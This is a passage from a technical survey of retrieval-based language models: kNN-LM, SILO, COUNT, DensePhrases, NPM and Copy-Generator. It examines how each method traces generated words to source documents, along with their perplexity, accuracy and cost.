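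The trace of a single word is a list of weighted contributions, and the largest one that can't be traced to a source comes from the model itself. The honeymoon sentence gets credit for the word "Hawaii", but it doesn't support the claim because it has nothing to do with Obama's birth.

As in REALM, a source's share describes its part in the calculation, not the effect of removing it. If someone deleted the nearest entry, the other two would divide its weight between them, and the probability of "Hawaii" would fall to about 0.22. That is a 36% drop, smaller than the entry's 49% share. In a real system, another neighbour would also take its place. The model's 44% share also depends on the corpus. In the main WikiText-103 experiment, the datastore holds the same text that trained the model, so a document can contribute through both its entries and the model's weights, but the trace records only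 the entries.

Khandelwal and colleagues print some retrieved contexts with their weights, so the same calculation can be done on real examples. In one, an article describes a singer's first operatic role as "in Bizet's", and the next word is "Carmen". The base model gave "Carmen" a probability of 0.167 and the neighbours gave it 0.624, which combine to 0.28 at λ = 0.25. The top neighbour, a sentence about the composer Gustav Mahler bringing new operas to a theatre, supplies about 32% of the combined probability, and the base model supplies about 45%. The Mahler sentence supports the general fact that Bizet wrote *Carmen*, but it doesn't show whether this singer performed in it.

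A better case is "For the PopMart Tour of 1997–", which continues with "1998". The top neighbour is a sentence about U2's song "Sunday Bloody Sunday" that gives the same dates for the same tour. It supplies only about 38% of the final probability, because the base model already gave "1998" a high probability. Another neighbour followed by "1998" is about building work delayed by El Niño.

kNN-LM also runs a new search for every token. A 20-token sentence comes with 20 lists of 1,024 neighbours, which need not share a document. The system could take "November" mainly from an article on an election and "1968" mainly from one on the *White Album*, even if no source contains the combined date. A reader could inspect the neighbour with the most weight for each token, but would have to check separately whether any one document supports the sentence.

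### How much perplexity falls

Khandelwal and colleagues tested models with 247 million parameters. Scores in the table are comparable only where the test text is the same.

| Test text | Text used to train the model | Datastore | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | none | 18.65 |
| WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | WikiText-103 | 16.12 |
| Wikipedia | 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | none | 19.59 |
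| Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | none | 15.17 |
| Wikipedia | 100 million tokens of Wikipedia | 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia | 13.73 |
| Books | Wikipedia | none | 34.84 |
| Books | Wikipedia | books | 20.47 |
| Books | books | none | 11.89 |

The often-quoted figure of 15.79 for WikiText-103 also includes a separate cache of words from earlier in the same test document.

A model trained on 100 million tokens, with a datastore of 3 billion, predicted Wikipedia better than a model of the same size trained on all 3 billion. A datastore of 1.6 billion tokens was enough to outperform that model, and perplexity was still falling at 3 billion. The best value of λ rose with the size of the datastore, so a larger share of each prediction came from entries that can be traced to their source text.

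### Why it falls

Part of the improvement comes from stored text that nearly repeats the test text. Drozdov, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?*, removed every datastore passage that shared a run of eight or more words with the WikiText-103 test set. Perplexity rose from 16.12 to 18.05, removing about three-quarters of the improvement over the base model's 18.65. On a collection of books, where passages repeat less often, the same filter removed only about 15% of the improvement. Traces are also easiest to read for near-duplicates, because a single neighbour dominates and its context closely matches the new text.

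The datastore also helps when it contains only the model's own training text, which is harder to explain. To find out why, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, changed one component of the system at a time. kNN-LM lowered their base model's perplexity from 21.75 to about 19.1. They then replaced the datastore of nearly 150 million entries with a small trained table of one vector per vocabulary token. Like kNN-LM's search, the table used the vector from just before the model's last processing step, whereas the model's own prediction uses the vector from after that step. Mixing the table's prediction with the model's recovered about 55% of the improvement without any retrieval.

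If a table with no sources can provide half the benefit, then some of the credit that kNN-LM gives to documents reflects a second reading of the model's internal state. The neighbours' shares are still arithmetically correct, but they overstate how much the system learned from those documents while generating the text. This is less of a problem when the datastore holds text that is new to the model, as in the books experiment.

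Xu and colleagues identified two more factors. The first is approximate search, which gave a better perplexity (19.17) than exact search with exact distances (19.74), perhaps because a little imprecision keeps the system from relying too heavily on its training text. The second is the softmax temperature, which divides the distances and so controls how strongly the nearest neighbour dominates. Adjusting it changed perplexity by up to 3.7% in some settings. A higher temperature also spreads credit for a word over more documents, so the sources traced for that word depend partly on a setting that researchers choose to minimize perplexity.

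Memorization alone didn't account for the improvement. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a second model until it could reproduce its training text perfectly, then mixed its predictions with the first model's. This lowered validation perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for kNN-LM. Xu and colleagues also failed to improve a model by mixing it with one that had overfitted the training set.

### Generated text is no better

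Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, tested whether the lower perplexity leads to better text when the model generates its own text. They took 5,000 extracts from WikiText-103, gave the model the first 100 tokens of each, and had it write another 150. The base model was GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, and the retrieved distribution had a weight (λ) of 0.25.

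Retrieval lowered perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6 but hardly changed the quality of the generated text. MAUVE rose from 0.773 to 0.793 with one sampling method and fell from 0.807 to 0.793 with another. A score for how well names in the output matched those in the original article fell from 0.14 to 0.13. Three professional editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the base model's text 51% of the time. The editors often disagreed, and both systems wrote such poor text that small differences would have been hard to see. The name score is also a weak test of accuracy, because an accurate continuation can mention different people. Still, these results don't suggest that drawing words from Wikipedia made the output more factual.

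The way the average works partly explains this. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct next token in only 42% of cases and lowered it in the rest. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2021) had earlier reported a similar result with a different base model, with 61% of tokens becoming less likely. With λ at 0.25, even a useless set of neighbours can cut a token's probability by at most a quarter, while a good set can raise it from 0.01 to about 0.26. On the logarithmic scale behind perplexity, that one gain outweighs eleven of the largest possible losses. Perplexity can therefore fall sharply while most predictions get slightly worse, and all of those predictions affect the text a model generates.

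Wang, Song and colleagues also found that as the output grew longer, the retrieved distribution became less certain, and faster than the model's own distribution did. They suspect that the model's text drifts away from anything in the datastore, so the search finds worse matches. If so, the neighbours listed for the end of a long answer are probably less relevant than those listed for its beginning.

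### Reasoning tasks and perfect retrieval

*Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) tested kNN-LM on 22 datasets with three larger models: Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). One datastore held 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each datastore lowered perplexity on the kind of text it contained.

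Retrieval usually helped a little on tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or the topic of an article. With the first datastore, for example, Llama 2's accuracy on customer reviews rose from 74.6% to 77.0%. Most scores fell on questions that require knowledge or reasoning. Llama 2 dropped from 41.8% to 38.3% on a set of difficult science questions and from 14.8% to 12.1% on school mathematics problems. On Natural Questions, the test on which REALM had gained seven points, Llama 2 fell from 23.2% to 22.5% and Llama 3 rose from 23.6% to 24.0%. The datastore included part of Wikipedia, which is the source of the answers to those questions.

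Some of the mistakes show that a word can have a real source and still be wrong. Asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the base model correctly answered Tesco. kNN-LM answered Asda, because the datastore contained a news article in which "Supermarket giant" came just before "Asda". Tracing the answer would lead to this article, which influenced the answer but doesn't support it. In another case, retrieval from the mathematics textbooks corrected a judgement about the sentiment of a sentence, even though the retrieved passages had nothing to do with that sentence. Geng and colleagues attribute the success to coincidence.

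One experiment tested whether better search would solve the problem by using datastores that always placed the correct answer among the neighbours. Llama 3's score rose to 46.4% on Natural Questions and to 49.9% on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles. Both figures are about twice the scores without retrieval, so poor search accounts for much of the problem. But the system still missed about half the points even with the correct answer among the neighbours, because it only combines probabilities for the next token and has no step that checks which neighbour answers the question. On a multiple-choice science test, where the system only has to rank the given options, the score reached 95.6%.

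### Rare tokens

Khandelwal and colleagues thought kNN-LM was especially good at predicting names, dates and technical terms, the words a reader most wants to check, because in some examples retrieval did much better than the base model. Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) tested this systematically in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model and a new split of WikiText-103 with more rare tokens in the test text. kNN-LM still lowered perplexity from 17.30 to 15.68, but the benefit came from common tokens. For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times in the 117-million-token datastore, the neighbours on average gave the correct token a lower probability than the base model did.

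"FreeBSD", the name of an operating system, occurred six times in the datastore. The neighbours gave it an average probability of 0.029, against 0.320 from the model. "Song" occurred 67,141 times, and the neighbours gave it a higher average probability than the model did, 0.525 against 0.421. At λ = 0.25, these averages imply that retrieved entries supplied about 3% of the probability of "FreeBSD" and 29% of that of "song", so less of the prediction can be traced to the datastore for the more informative word.

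The main cause is that the search often misses rare tokens. When a token had fewer than ten entries, it was missing from the 1,024 neighbours more than half the time. Nishida and colleagues found that the entries for such tokens lie scattered among entries for other tokens, and that compression distorts the rare tokens' vectors more. Changing the number of neighbours or the temperature didn't help. They measured average probability, which isn't quite what perplexity measures, and a few large successes on rare tokens could coexist with a poor average. Khandelwal and colleagues may have found such successes, since they looked for examples where retrieval had clearly helped.

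### The cost of a search at every token

A datastore needs far more space than the text it comes from. He and colleagues put the full datastore for WikiText-103 at 200 gigabytes. Khandelwal and colleagues made the size manageable by compressing each key from 1,024 numbers to 64 bytes for searching. Speed is a bigger obstacle. In tests by He and colleagues, the base model processed 3,847 tokens per second and kNN-LM processed 277. Reading the full vectors from disk to compute exact distances cut kNN-LM's speed to less than one token per second.

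One way to speed up kNN-LM is to train a small network to predict when retrieval would be of little use. Skipping half the searches raised the speed to 530 tokens per second with almost no change in perplexity, and combining this with a smaller datastore and shorter vectors made the system up to six times as fast. Each shortcut also affects how tokens are traced to their sources. A token generated without a search has no recorded source, and a system that merges similar entries to save space has to keep a list of their original positions so that tokens can still be traced to documents.

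Drozdov and colleagues gave the retrieved distribution a larger weight, λ, when the nearest stored context was more similar to the prefix. This lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 16.12 to 15.50. It would also make traces more useful, because documents would get the most credit when the match is close.

### SILO and removable sources

Deleting a document from RETRO's database doesn't remove what the model's weights have memorized from it. Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *SILO Language Models* by keeping removable text out of training. They trained models with 1.3 billion parameters only on text with low legal risk, such as court decisions, old books and permissively licensed code. They put copyrighted or private text in a datastore that the model consults while it runs. Owners could then receive credit when the system used their text, or withdraw it.

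The main comparison was with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on text with restrictive or unclear licences. Across eight kinds of text, SILO's average perplexity was 19.0 without a datastore and 12.0 with kNN-LM, against 11.3 for Pythia. By the team's calculation, the datastore closed about 90% of the gap. Placing a retrieved passage in the prompt instead lowered perplexity only to 16.9. The test was favourable to kNN-LM because each kind of text had its own datastore of up to a billion tokens from the same source. Results also varied widely between kinds of text, with SILO beating Pythia on news (8.0 against 12.0) but staying well behind on modern books (17.4 against 12.6).

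Min and colleagues tested the effect of removing text from the datastore, using the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured how well SILO predicted each novel, first with the other six in the datastore and then with none of them. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the novels and 16.5 without them, compared with 17.4 for the model with no datastore. Deleting the novels therefore removed about 80% of the datastore's benefit, and the rest came from other books.

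Deleting a novel from the datastore leaves behind any passages quoted in reviews or on fan sites until somebody finds and removes them. Because deletion works by document and not by fact, the book's plot may also survive in a summary.

SILO assigns credit using the same neighbour lists as any kNN-LM. In one example, the correct next word in the sixth novel is "Azkaban", the wizards' prison, and the top neighbour is a passage from the fourth novel in which a character recalls being sent there. That seems a reasonable basis for crediting the author. In another, the correct next word is "module", in a programmer's comment that begins "Kernel", and the top neighbour is a file with a named copyright holder and a GNU licence. The system can display the licence notice, but few people would think the copyright holder deserves credit for the word "module". Min and colleagues imagine paying owners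 whenever their data contributes to a prediction. Such a scheme would need rules for handling the hundreds of small contributions to each ordinary word.

The design leaves legal questions open. Min and colleagues note that an operator may still need permission to put copyrighted text in the datastore, and that SILO can still reproduce such text word for word. Searching the datastore is also slow. On their hardware, which had slow disk access, the model alone processed 1,829 tokens per second, and searching a billion entries cut this to between 27 and 71, depending on how thorough the search was.

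### COUNT, which keeps the statistics and drops the source

COUNT, the method in *The Count* (Magnusson, Smith and Koh, 2026), also looks up what usually follows the current text, but it avoids most of kNN-LM's overhead. It uses counts of every n-gram (a run of *n* consecutive tokens) up to six tokens long in a large training corpus. The resulting table lists the most frequent next tokens and their scores for each history, the short run of tokens that comes before. The basic score is the number of times the token followed the history divided by the number of times the history occurred. If "was born in" appears 10,000 times and "Hawaii" follows it 50 times, the score is 0.005.

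COUNT also uses the scores earlier in the model than kNN-LM, which mixes retrieved predictions into the output. COUNT adds up the model's own vectors for the likely next tokens, weighted by their scores, and feeds the sum into the first layer. The model learns to use this input during training. In tests on models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, a standard model needed 46% to 89% more computation to predict text as well as one with COUNT. The largest table is 797 gigabytes, but it fits in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on graphics processors. The 1-billion-parameter model generated text at about 96% of its normal speed.

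COUNT has some of the flexibility of a datastore, since an operator can read a row, correct it, or swap in a table from another field without retraining the model. Magnusson and colleagues mixed in tables built from mathematical, medical and legal text, and the model's predictions improved on average in each field.

The table can't provide a source. Its entry for "was born in" records how many times "Hawaii" came next, but not the 50 places where it did. In kNN-LM, each of those places would have its own entry, with a vector and a position that the system could report. Removing a document is also harder than in kNN-LM. An operator would have to subtract the document's n-grams from the totals or recount the corpus, and the model's weights would still reflect the document if it was in the training text. Magnusson and colleagues regard the missing detail as useful for sharing data, because an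 organization may be able to release counts from documents that it can't publish. They add that counts for rare, long n-grams can still reveal fragments of the original text.

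## DensePhrases, where the answer is a phrase from the corpus

DensePhrases, from Korea University and Princeton, answers a question by finding one phrase in Wikipedia and returning it unchanged. Unlike kNN-LM, where part of every word's probability comes from the model itself and has no source, it never scores a vocabulary. It can only answer questions whose answer is a short run of words in the corpus.

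In most question-answering systems of the time, a retriever selected passages, and a second model, the reader, processed them together with the question and marked the answer. Princeton NLP's *Phrase Retrieval and Beyond* traces the alternative to a 2018 proposal to compute a vector for every phrase in advance, so that answering a question takes only a search for the phrase whose vector has the largest dot product with the question's vector. *Real-Time Open-Domain Question Answering with Dense-Sparse Phrase Index* extended this to all of English Wikipedia with a system called DenSPI, which also relied on vectors that record which words a text contains. In *Learning Dense Representations of Phrases at Scale*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2020) built DensePhrases without these word-matching vectors.

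### Start and end vectors

A phrase here is any run of up to 20 words, grammatical or not. English Wikipedia has about 3 billion words, and nearly every word can start 20 phrases, so there are about 60 billion phrases to choose from.

DensePhrases avoids storing them separately. A network reads each paragraph and produces one vector for each word in its context. The vector of a phrase is the vector of its first word followed by the vector of its last word. Two further networks turn the question into a start vector and an end vector, and the score of the phrase from word *i* to word *j* is

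$$\text{score}(i, j) = h_i \cdot q_{\text{start}} + h_j \cdot q_{\text{end}}$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the stored word vectors. Suppose the question is when George Harrison's first solo album came out, and a paragraph contains the words "in November 1968", with these scores:

| Word | Score as the start | Score as the end |
|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 |
| November | 6 | 2 |
| 1968 | 4 | 7 |

"November 1968" scores 6 + 7 = 13, "1968" alone scores 11, and "in November 1968" scores 8, so the system returns "November 1968". Three stored vectors are enough to score all six phrases in this fragment. For all of Wikipedia, storing each phrase separately would take about 40 times the space, since there are 20 times as many phrases as words and each phrase vector is twice as long. Because each score is a sum, the system can look up the best starts and the best ends separately, then combine those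 that lie in the right order and no more than 20 words apart.

### Training the encoders

The main difficulty is that the system has to compute the word vectors before the question is asked. A reader model can process "1968" together with a question about Harrison, but DensePhrases needs one vector for "1968" that will suit any question.

Lee and colleagues trained the networks on two collections of questions with marked answers, SQuAD and Natural Questions. For each question, the training raises the scores of the correct start and end relative to every other word in the passage. People had written only a few questions per passage, so the researchers used another model to generate a question for each name or other entity in a passage. They kept the questions that a separate reader answered correctly, which added about 1.1 million questions for the Natural Questions passages alone. They also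 trained DensePhrases to imitate the probabilities of a reader that processes the question and passage together. On SQuAD, with the correct passage supplied, the generated questions raised accuracy from 73.2% to 76.3%, and the imitation raised it further to 78.3%. A comparable reader scored 85.7%, so computing the vectors in advance still lowered accuracy.

Choosing a phrase from one passage is much easier than choosing one from all of Wikipedia, so DensePhrases is also trained with wrong answers, called negatives, from other passages. Questions are processed in batches, and the answers to the other questions in a batch can serve as negatives with almost no extra computation. Keeping the answers from the previous two batches provides more. In a test collection of about 6,000 passages, accuracy was 35.3% without these negatives, 54.2% with those from the same batch, and 60.4% when those from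 earlier batches were added. Going back four batches gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because the older stored vectors were out of date.

After building the index, Lee and colleagues froze it and trained only the question networks, a step called query-side fine-tuning. For each training question, the system searches the full index, and the training raises the scores of retrieved phrases that match the accepted answer. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 40.9% on Natural Questions and from 31.9% to 50.7% on TriviaQA. The training checks only a phrase's wording, so if the answer is "1968", it rewards any retrieved "1968", including one from an unrelated article.

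### The size of the index

Few words are likely to start or end an answer, so a filter trained on the marked answers removes about 75% of the word vectors, leaving 770 million. Each vector has 768 numbers, compressed to half a byte each, so the remaining vectors take up about 296 of the index's 320 gigabytes. DenSPI needed 1,200 gigabytes, and a later, improved version needed 1,547.

The filter also limits what the system can return, since no answer can start or end with a word the filter has removed. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap for Dense Phrase Retrieval* that filtering can still improve accuracy up to a point, because it removes more wrong candidates than right ones.

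### Accuracy and speed

The table compares DensePhrases with two systems that retrieve and then read, REALM and DPR (Dense Passage Retriever, from Facebook), and with the improved version of DenSPI. Accuracy is again the percentage of exact matches.

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | CuratedTREC | TriviaQA | SQuAD | Questions per second (GPU) | Questions per second (CPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
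| REALM | 40.4 | 40.7 | 42.9 | not reported | not reported | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| DPR with a reader | 41.5 | 42.4 | 49.4 | 56.8 | 24.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 |
| DenSPI, improved | 14.5 | 17.3 | 35.7 | 34.4 | 40.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| DensePhrases | 40.9 | 37.5 | 51.0 | 50.7 | 38.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

DensePhrases was about as accurate as the two-step systems on Natural Questions, better than both on CuratedTREC, and worse than both on WebQuestions. The improved DenSPI had been trained only on SQuAD, but adding Natural Questions to its training data raised its Natural Questions score by just two points. DensePhrases was much faster than DPR, especially on ordinary processors, where it was over 300 times as fast. The speed comparison with REALM is less fair because REALM's software handled questions one at a time, while DensePhrases handled 64 together.

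Kim and colleagues later raised DensePhrases' score on Natural Questions to 44.0% with better training, still below the 51.4% of Fusion-in-Decoder, which generates its answer from many passages.

### Exact provenance and wrong answers

Every answer from DensePhrases is a pair of positions in a named document, so all of the output can be traced to a source. The link is also faithful in a strong sense, because the system has no other source of words. If every "November 1968" were deleted from the index, the system could no longer give that answer. Deleting a single occurrence might not change the answer, since the next-best phrase could have the same words.

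The weights still affect which phrase the system picks. *Optimizing Test-Time Query Representations for Dense Retrieval* (Sung, Park and colleagues, 2022) reports that a version of DensePhrases answered 63.3% of the questions in Natural Questions that paraphrased a training question, but only 23.9% of those where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in training. The system takes its answers from Wikipedia in both groups, but much of its ability to find them seems to come from training on versions of the same questions.

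A phrase can have an exact source and still be the wrong answer. Sung and colleagues give the example "which type of wave requires a medium for transmission?", to which sound is a correct answer. The first ten phrases that DensePhrases retrieved were all wrong, though each could be traced to the exact place in Wikipedia where it appeared. "Sound" came first after three rounds of adjusting the question's vector, with guidance from a model that read the question and the retrieved sentences together.

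Using that model only to re-rank the top ten phrases also raised accuracy, from 41.6% to 47.0% on Natural Questions and from 56.3% to 65.4% on TriviaQA. So in many of the failures, the right phrase was already among the top ten, but the system had ranked a phrase that answered a different question above it.

The DensePhrases paper illustrates how a system could easily take a wrong answer from the right passage, with the question "Who is next in line to be the monarch of England?" The passage names both "Charles, Prince of Wales" and "Prince George". If the system returned "Prince George", it would have copied the phrase accurately from the right document and paragraph, but the answer would be wrong. The index comes from a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so even "Charles", which that copy supports, has been out of date since he became king in 2022.

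The usual accuracy scores don't measure whether the source supports the answer. They compare only the wording, so a matching "1968" counts as correct even if it comes from the wrong article. Lee and colleagues used a stricter measure on two tests of slot filling, where the system receives a subject and a relation, such as a singer and "place of birth", and must supply the missing item. An answer counts only if the system also retrieves the right evidence document, though the measure doesn't check the sentence within it. After training on 10,000 examples, DensePhrases scored 27.8% on one test and 41.3% on the other. A system that retrieved passages and wrote its answer from them scored 23.1% and 36.8%.

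### Finding passages by their phrases

A system that retrieves phrases can also retrieve the passages that contain them. *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (Lee, Wettig and Chen, 2021) tested DensePhrases as a passage retriever without retraining it, scoring each passage by its best phrase. On Natural Questions, the top passage contained an accepted answer 51.1% of the time, compared with 44.2% for DPR, which is designed to retrieve passages. With 20 passages, the two were about equal. The advantage at the top of the list is useful when a reader model receives few passages. Given only five, the reader answered 44.2% of the development questions correctly with passages from DensePhrases and 37.8% with passages from DPR.

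The researchers think the negative examples used in training explain this result. DPR learns to tell one passage from another, often by topic alone, while DensePhrases also learns to reject the wrong phrases inside the right passage. To test this, the researchers removed the sentence containing the answer from a passage and measured how well each system ranked the original above the edited version. DensePhrases did better, though the researchers acknowledge that this test may favour it.

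The same version of DensePhrases gave the exact answer to 41.3% of the questions. So for roughly another 10%, the phrase it chose didn't match an accepted answer, but the passage containing that phrase included one. Some of these mismatches will be trivial, such as an extra word at the edge of the phrase. In the other cases, a reader who opened the link could have found a better answer in the same passage.

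Lee and colleagues also compressed the index from 307 to 69 gigabytes with no loss of accuracy after retraining the question networks on the compressed vectors. Newer retrievers such as *H+ Embedding* (2026) continue the approach, storing a limited number of phrase vectors for each document alongside one vector for the whole document. Cao and colleagues reused the DensePhrases encoder to write running text.

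### Filling a blank without a vocabulary

DensePhrases takes a question as input and is trained on marked answers. *Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (Min, Shi and colleagues, 2022) applies the same start-and-end search to predicting missing text, the basic task of a language model. The paper's model, NPM, fills a blank with a phrase from a corpus. It has 354 million parameters, about as many as REALM, but no table of vocabulary vectors and no softmax over a vocabulary.

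NPM replaces the blank with two special markers, and the network turns them into a start vector and an end vector. It then scores each candidate string *v* by adding up every place where the string occurs:

$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{(i,j)\,:\,c_{i:j} = v} \Big( e^{\,\text{sim}(q_{\text{start}},\, c_i)} + e^{\,\text{sim}(q_{\text{end}},\, c_j)} \Big)$$

Here $c_{i:j}$ is the text from token *i* to token *j* of the corpus, and sim is a scaled dot product between vectors. Because the score is a sum, provenance is less simple than in DensePhrases. A filled blank can have many sources, each contributing a share of the score, as in kNN-LM. But the shares add up to the whole score, because the model's own vocabulary contributes nothing to it.

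Min and colleagues trained the network on ordinary text without questions. They hid phrases that also occurred in another sequence of the same batch, and trained the network to bring the two markers' vectors close to those of the first and last tokens in the other occurrences. If the hidden phrase is "the Seattle Seahawks", the markers should match the same phrase in another sequence. They filled each batch with sequences from the same document where they could, so that matching phrases usually had related contexts.

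"Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling" tests NPM on questions and on facts rewritten as sentences with a blank, without training it on either. Some baselines received passages found by BM25, a word-matching search. Scores are the percentage of answers that match exactly.

| Model | Parameters | T-REx facts | Google-RE facts | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 25.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 11.4 |
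| GPT-3 with BM25 passages | 175 billion | 32.0 | 11.4 | 44.9 | 6.4 |
| OPT with BM25 passages | 13 billion | 18.9 | 3.8 | 34.0 | 10.7 |
| NPM | 354 million | 34.5 | 27.9 | 32.2 | 10.8 |

NPM did best on the two sets of facts, although GPT-3 was about 500 times as large. It scored well below GPT-3 on TriviaQA and far below DensePhrases, which had been trained on such questions, on Natural Questions. NPM also depended heavily on BM25 to narrow its search to three passages. Without that step, its score on T-REx fell from 34.5% to 16.1%.

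When the researchers replaced the corpus, a 2019 copy of Wikipedia, with a 2022 copy without retraining the model, accuracy on new or changed facts rose from 2.9% to 17.5%, and accuracy on unchanged facts stayed about the same. REALM, by contrast, kept predicting "Thatcher" as prime minister after a similar replacement, because it could still draw the name from its vocabulary.

Copying whole phrases also helps with rare names. NPM, which was trained only on English text, was right 52.4% of the time when asked for names in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, such as the Korean name of a bridge in Seoul. The best of the other English-only models scored 24.6%, using passages retrieved with BM25. NPM could copy these names from English Wikipedia, which often gives them in an article's first sentence.

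The source of a copied phrase may not support the claim that the phrase completes. In the paper's main illustration, NPM completes "Hagios Demetrios is located in" with "Thessaloniki", taken from a description of Saint Demetrius as "the patron saint of Thessaloniki". The church is in that city, but the words around the copied name are about the saint. NPM can also classify the tone of a product review by filling a blank with a word such as "awesome" from a review of something else. That other review helps NPM choose a label but is not evidence about the product. Across nine classification tasks, NPM averaged 76.4%, compared with 72.1% for RoBERTa, the model it started from.

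The vectors for English Wikipedia take up 1.4 terabytes, and searching them makes NPM slower than a model of the same size without retrieval. A greater limitation is that NPM's network reads the text on both sides of a blank, so it can't easily write a continuation from left to right. Copy-Generator writes from left to right by choosing one phrase after another.

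## Copy-Generator, where text is assembled from copied phrases

*Copy is All You Need* (Lan, Cai and colleagues, 2023), from Tencent AI Lab and the Beijing Institute of Technology, introduced Copy-Generator, or CoG. CoG writes by repeatedly choosing a phrase to copy and adding it to the text so far. It can also add single tokens from an ordinary vocabulary, so not all of its output has a source.

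### How CoG chooses the next piece

The prefix encoder, a network with the same architecture as GPT-2, turns the text so far into a vector. It processes copied phrases as ordinary tokens, so the model's next choice depends on the words already written but not on which documents they came from.

A second network, the phrase encoder, is a version of BERT that processes each document in advance. As in DensePhrases, a phrase's vector combines a start vector for its first token with an end vector for its last. The same words in two documents count as two separate candidates. CoG also includes the 50,257 tokens of GPT-2's vocabulary as candidates, for use when no phrase in the collection fits. Each of these tokens has a fixed vector that is not tied to any document.

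A candidate's score is the dot product of its vector with the prefix vector, and one softmax turns all the scores into probabilities. Suppose the prefix is "The Dune film was released" and there are only three candidates. The phrase "in theaters on October 22, 2021 in the United States" scores 3, and the vocabulary tokens "in" and "on" score 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. CoG either takes the candidate with the highest score (greedy search) or picks at random from the most likely candidates.

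CoG selects each piece of text as a single entry from a single list, so each piece has either one exact source or none, whereas a word generated by kNN-LM can have many partial sources.

Scoring every phrase in a large collection at each step would be too slow, so CoG searches in two stages. It first uses the passage retriever DPR to fetch the 1,024 documents most relevant to the prefix, and then scores only the phrases in those documents. In the main experiment, this left about 951,000 phrases to score on average. Cao and colleagues point out that CoG may miss the best phrase in the collection, because the first stage may not fetch the document that contains it.

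### Which words have a source

In Lan and colleagues' example, the system continues "The Dune film was released" with three copied phrases and three vocabulary tokens.

| Piece of the continuation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "in theaters on October 22, 2021 in the United States" | a document |
| "and was extremely well-received by critics and audiences" | a document |
| "Before" | the vocabulary |
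| "that" | the vocabulary |
| "," | the vocabulary |
| "the film premiered at the 78th International Film Festival on September 3, 2021." | a document |

Of the 33 words, 31 have a source. The other two, "Before that", state the order of the two events and have no source. In this case a reader can check the order by comparing the dates, both of which are correct.

The copied phrases also take part of their meaning from the words around them. In the continuation, "the film" means *Dune*, but in the source it means whichever film that document describes. The phrase about critics and audiences has no subject. A reader can follow the links to check whether all three phrases are about *Dune* in their sources, but CoG has no step that checks this.

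In practice, the copied pieces are much shorter than in this illustration. When CoG picked at random from the more likely candidates, 43% of the pieces were single tokens, 22% had two tokens, and only 3% had six, the longest length reported. With greedy search, 58% were single tokens. These figures combine single tokens copied from documents with those taken from the vocabulary, so they can't be used to calculate the attribution ratio, the share of generated tokens that come from the corpus. The random-sampling figures imply an average of about 2.2 tokens per piece, so a continuation of 128 tokens would consist of nearly 60 pieces, and a reader would learn very little from a source link for a piece such as "in the".

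Some of the paper's other samples contain errors where copied phrases were joined. In one, CoG copied the wind speed "106 km/h" and then copied "75 mph" from a document that gave it as the equivalent of 120 km/h. Each figure was copied accurately, but they don't match, because 106 km/h is about 66 mph. In another, CoG copied "Rhine and Main" from a sentence about the Prussian army leaving "the Rhine and Main river valleys". It left out "river valleys", so the new text was about the rivers instead of the valleys. The copied phrases in both samples can be traced to their exact sources, which would help a reader find the errors, but only if the reader read each source in context.

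Lan and colleagues also warn that copied text could lead to copyright disputes. They advise operators to check the copyright of the source documents and leave out private or strictly protected ones. They recommend quoting the source explicitly, especially when a copied phrase is long, which is possible because CoG records the document and position of each copied phrase. A rule based on phrase length could still miss some copying, since several short phrases in a row might come from the same passage.

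### Cutting the training text into phrases

Ordinary text doesn't come divided into phrases, so Lan and colleagues had to create training examples. Their algorithm goes through each document from left to right. At each point, it looks for the longest run of tokens that also appears in another document. If the run has more than two tokens, it becomes a phrase, and the algorithm records where the other copy is. Otherwise, the algorithm labels the next token as coming from the vocabulary and moves on.

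For example, one document might contain the sentence "Harrison recorded the album in London and Bombay", a second "recorded the album in London", and a third "London and Bombay". Each word counts as one token here.

1. No run of three or more words starting with "Harrison" appears elsewhere, so "Harrison" becomes a vocabulary token.
2. The longest match starting at "recorded" is "recorded the album in London", which becomes a phrase.
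3. The remaining words, "and Bombay", are too short to form a phrase, so each becomes a vocabulary token.

The result is [Harrison] [recorded the album in London] [and] [Bombay]. A different division, [Harrison] [recorded the album in] [London and Bombay], would have traced every word but the first to a source. The algorithm doesn't choose it because it is greedy, meaning it always takes the longest phrase available at the current point, even if this prevents a later match.

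As in the fine-tuning of DensePhrases, only the wording has to match, so the document containing "recorded the album in London" may be about another musician. To save time, the algorithm searches only the 1,024 documents most similar to the one it is dividing, so the source is usually on a related topic, which makes it more likely, but not certain, to support the statement.

### Training CoG to choose between phrases

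The training uses a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for scoring the right candidate above the wrong ones. For one phrase, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp(q \cdot p)}{\sum_{p' \in P} \exp(q \cdot p') + \sum_{w \in V} \exp(q \cdot v_w)}$$

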